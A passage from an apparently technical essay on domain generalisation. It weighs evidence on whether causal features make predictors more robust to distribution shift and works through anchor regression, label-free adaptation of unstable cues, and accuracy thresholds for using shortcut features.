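In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested whether models that use only causes work better in new conditions. They collected 16 prediction tasks using tables of data about people, covering health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset had a natural division between training and test data. For example, models that predicted income were tested on people in New England after training on people from the rest of the United States.

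For each task, they chose a strict set of *causal* features, which almost certainly affect the outcome and which the outcome is unlikely to affect. For diabetes, this set included education and past smoking. A wider set of *arguably causal* features added those whose causal direction was uncertain, such as obesity, since diabetes treatment can also cause weight gain. They then trained about 42,000 models on these two sets and on all the available features.

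Models that used all the features had the best accuracy in all 16 tasks, both on familiar groups and on new ones, allowing for the margin of error. In 7 tasks, their accuracy also fell significantly less on new groups than that of the strictly causal models. Five tasks included features that the outcome probably causes, such as high blood pressure for diabetes. Adding these to the causal features improved accuracy on new groups in all five, although models using only these features did very badly in two of them.

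The comparison with the strict set is less informative than it looks because that set had only 4 of the 25 features for diabetes and 5 of the 7,491 for deaths in hospital. In 7 of the 16 tasks, the models that used it did little more than predict the most common outcome. The wider set makes a fairer comparison. In 15 tasks, models that used it lost about as much accuracy as models that used all the features, so choosing features more selectively had not made the models noticeably more stable.

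Nastl and Hardt based their causal labels on published research and their own judgement, and they accept that some are probably wrong. To check whether mistakes mattered, they removed or added one feature at a time and tried 500 random sets of features for each task. Almost none of these did better than using all the features. The exception was predicting whether students would answer a question correctly, where accuracy on new groups rose when the skill the question tested was left out. That skill is clearly a cause of whether a student answers correctly, so the exception does not favour causal features either.

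Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that these datasets did not meet the conditions under which causal features should help. In three of the tasks with the largest gaps in accuracy, many of the supposedly causal features were the ones whose relationship with the outcome changed most between groups, while many non-causal features had relationships that hardly changed. In the income task, the unstable features included race and place of birth. Machlanski and colleagues infer that Nastl and Hardt had mislabelled some features or that unmeasured variables had affected both the features and the outcome.

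This explains the result but gives a developer little reason to prefer causal features. If a feature counts as causal only when its relationship with the outcome is stable, causal features are stable by definition, and the developer still has to find out which ones they are. Real causal effects can also vary from place to place. Nastl and Hardt mention that smaller classes seem to have helped pupils in Tennessee much more than in California.

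Machlanski and colleagues also simulated data in which the causal model does better. The outcome was the sum of a fixed multiple of one feature, a term combining other features, and noise. The sign of the combined term was reversed in the test data. A model that used only the first feature did better after the reversal and worse without it. However, their formula calculates the outcome from all the features, which makes them all causes, so the simulation shows the value of stable features rather than causal ones.

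### What causal predictors guarantee

The case for causal features is strongest when conditions may change a great deal. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) starts from a known property of causal models. If a model includes all the direct causes of an outcome, the outcome's distribution given those causes stays the same even when someone changes the causes or other variables. This is not guaranteed if someone changes the outcome directly or changes a hidden variable that affects it.

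Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, show what this guarantee costs. In their example, a hidden variable *H* affects both the input *X* and the target *Y*:

*X* = *A* + *H* + noise, and *Y* = *X* + 2*H* + noise.

In training, *A* is +1 or −1 at random, and *H* and both noise terms have a variance of 1. Raising *X* by 1 raises *Y* by 1, so the causal coefficient is 1. Ordinary regression gives 5/3, because a high *X* also suggests a high *H*. If *A* is later replaced by a fixed shift of size *t*, predicting *Y* as *bX* gives an average squared error of

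(1 − *b*)²(*t*² + 1) + (3 − *b*)² + 1.

*Anchor regression* is a compromise that penalises errors that vary with a known source of variation, here *A*. A stronger penalty protects against larger shifts. With the penalty set to 5, the coefficient is 9/7.

| Coefficient | Error at a shift of 1, as in training | Shift of 2 | Shift of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression, 5/3 | 3.67 | 5.00 | 10.33 |
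| Anchor regression, 9/7 | 4.10 | 4.35 | 5.33 |
| Causal, 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The causal coefficient beats ordinary regression only when the shift in the input is more than twice as large as in training. In another example, where the hidden variable shifts instead, the causal coefficient does worse than ordinary regression however large the shift is.

Some evidence from real hospitals supports the compromise. Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, used records of 400,000 patients from nine intensive-care databases. Doctors give vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, to very ill patients, so their use is associated with a higher death rate. The strength of that association depends on each hospital's policy, so the cue might not transfer between hospitals. When the researchers predicted a measure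 of kidney function, anchor regression and a version based on decision trees reduced the squared error by about 1% to 3% in several databases not used for training.

These gains are small, but for some databases a model trained only on local patients would have needed about twice as many patients to match the improvement. The benefit was greatest where the outside data was least useful, as the theory predicts. But the strength of the penalty was difficult to choose. A weak penalty did best in tests on the more similar hospitals but was too weak for the most unusual ones, such as a children's hospital in China.

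A few labelled examples from the new setting can help a developer choose between a cautious model and one that uses more cues. Kostin and colleagues prove that, for linear models, the number needed is roughly inversely proportional to the difference between the models' errors, so halving the difference roughly doubles the number. Large shifts tend to create large differences, so a few examples may be enough when the choice matters most. When the difference is too small for the available examples, no method can reliably pick the better model.

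### Adapting an unstable cue without labels

A developer may also be able to keep an unstable cue and relearn what it means in each new setting. Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, do this without new labels. They first train a model on features whose relationship with the label is stable. In the new setting, they use this model's predictions as provisional labels to teach a second model how the unstable cue now relates to the label.

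The provisional labels contain mistakes, but the method can correct for them. Suppose two classes are equally common, the stable model is right 75% of the time for each, and the cue agrees with the provisional labels in 30% of new examples. Let *q* be the unknown share of examples in which the cue matches the *true* label. The cue and the provisional label agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

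0.75*q* + 0.25(1 − *q*) = 0.30,

which gives *q* = 0.10. The cue is wrong 90% of the time, so doing the opposite of what it indicates is right 90% of the time. The second model ends up more accurate than the one that taught it.

This works if the stable feature keeps the same relationship with the label, does better than chance in the new setting, and makes mistakes that are unrelated to the cue among examples with the same true label. The third condition would fail if, for instance, a blurred photograph hid both the animal's shape and its background.

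The researchers simulated data with the same percentages as in this example. After the cue reversed, ordinary training scored 9.9%, IRM scored 74.9% by ignoring the cue, and the new method scored 89.2%. The new method also scored 88.6% on simulated data that broke the third condition, and the researchers have not established why. The gains on real pictures were smaller. When the test pictures were sketches and the training pictures were in other styles, accuracy was 65.4% with ordinary training, 69.7% with the new method without its adaptation step, and 71.8% with the full method. On a set of medical images, all the methods did about equally well.

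Finding a stable model is likely to be the hardest part. The method also needs many unlabelled examples from the new setting, so it cannot protect the first patients at a new hospital.

### When using the cue pays

If a developer cannot adapt the cue, the choice depends on how likely it is to fail. The earlier classifier with two features was 98.7% accurate when it used both, and 9% accurate when the shortcut feature reversed. The core feature alone gave 84.1% either way. Let *p* be the share of cases in which the shortcut feature is reversed. Using it gives higher average accuracy when

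98.7(1 − *p*) + 9*p* > 84.1,

which simplifies to *p* < 14.6/89.7, or about 16%. In general, the threshold is *G*/(*G* + *L*), where *G* is the accuracy gained while the cue holds and *L* is the accuracy lost when it fails.

The same formula works with measured accuracies. Grunenwald and colleagues found that IRM was 2.2 to 11.7 percentage points less accurate than ordinary training while the planted cues held. For their book reviews, ordinary training would be the better choice if the cue reversed in few enough cases: less than 9% when the label generated the cue, less than 21% when a confounder linked the two, and less than 24% when selection linked them.

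The threshold applies to the share of cases handled while the cue is reversed, which monitoring can reduce. Suppose a cue has a 50% chance of reversing during the year, but the developer would notice and retrain the model within a month. The expected share is then at most 0.5 × 1/12, or about 4%, well below the 16% threshold. A developer who found out only at the end of the year might lose much more.

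Errors can also do more harm in some cases than in others, as with collapsed lungs in untreated and treated patients. If each error is *k* times as harmful when the cue is reversed, the threshold becomes *G*/(*G* + *kL*). For the two-feature classifier, *G* is 14.6 and *L* is 75.1 if the cue reverses, or about 17 if it becomes uninformative.

| What happens when the cue fails | Use it if the share of failures is below |
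|---|---|
| It becomes uninformative, and all errors cost the same | 46% |
| It reverses, and all errors cost the same | 16% |
| It reverses, and errors then cost 5 times as much | 3.7% |
| It reverses, and errors then cost 10 times as much | 1.9% |

These thresholds apply to average accuracy. A hospital that needed at least 80% accuracy in every ward would have to reject the cue if there were any realistic chance of a reversal.

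High average accuracy can also hide a high error rate in one group. Suppose the cue is always reversed for a group that makes up 5% of the population. Using it raises overall accuracy from 84.1% to 94.2%, but lowers accuracy for that group from 84.1% to 9%. By the formula, using the cue is still better unless an error in the small group counts for more than about 3.7 times as much as one in the majority. This harm can occur without any distribution shift, so a test on new data from the same population would give the same high average. This is one reason Bell and Wang's classification has a separate standard of harmfulness.

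The threshold is hardest to apply when people have a reason to change the cue. Makers of fake speech can easily add silence to the start of a recording. If half of all recordings are fake and the two-feature classifier is used to detect them, its shortcut feature stops helping once about a third of the fakes reverse it, because that reaches the threshold of 16% of all recordings. Past data may contain no reversals, since nobody had a reason to cause one until the detector came into use. Causal features are often safer because changing a cause tends to change the outcome too. A borrower who pays off debts to get a better credit score may also become less likely to default.

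A shortcut can be good enough when nobody has a reason to interfere and the rules keep conditions fixed. Sturm accepted that for some uses of a "horse", his term for a system that appears to solve a task but relies on cues irrelevant to it.

### Predictions and interventions

A cue that is reliable for prediction can still be useless for changing the outcome. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of storks, whose numbers correlate with human birth rates. A model could use a count of storks to help predict births, but a government could not raise the birth rate by breeding storks. High accuracy on new data would not make that policy any better, because the data would still come from a world where nobody had intervened.

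Acting on a prediction is safe if the action doesn't affect the relationship between the cue and the outcome. A harbour master can use moonlight to decide when a ship should sail, because the ship's departure changes neither the moon nor the tide. Doctors who followed the asthma rule, by contrast, might have withheld the care that made it accurate.

To decide whom to admit, a doctor needs to know how much difference hospital treatment makes. Suppose one patient has a 5% risk of dying in hospital and a 30% risk at home, and another has a 10% risk in hospital and an 11% risk at home. A model trained on hospital records could correctly rank the second patient as higher risk. But if there is only one bed, it should go to the first patient, whose risk it would reduce by 25 percentage points instead of 1.

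Nastl and Hardt's 16 comparisons do not settle this kind of question, because they measured the accuracy of predictions, not the results of acting on them. Nastl and Hardt suggest that causal methods may help predict deaths from pneumonia outside hospital, which is what the Pittsburgh researchers needed to know.
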